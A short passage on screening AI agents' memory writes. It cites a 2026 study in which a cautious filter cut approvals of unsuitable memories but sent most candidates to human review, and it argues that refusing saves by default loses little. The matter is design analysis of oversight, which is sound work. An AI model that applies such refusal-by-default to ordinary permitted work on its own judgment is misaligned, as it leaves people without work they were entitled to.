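The workload can be much larger than in this example. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) tested a cautious system on 120 candidate memories from agents' work. The system reduced the approval rate for unsuitable memories from 37.1% to 3.2%, but sent 69.2% of the candidates to review. At that rate, 6,920 of every 10,000 writes would need review, which would take about 115 hours at one minute each.

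The base rate was very different in another setting from that study, where human reviewers examined 133 high-impact candidate memories from outside coding agents and judged none safe to save automatically. Most of the reported problems were ordinary, such as copied files and debugging notes with no later use. Refusing to save candidates like these by default would lose very little.
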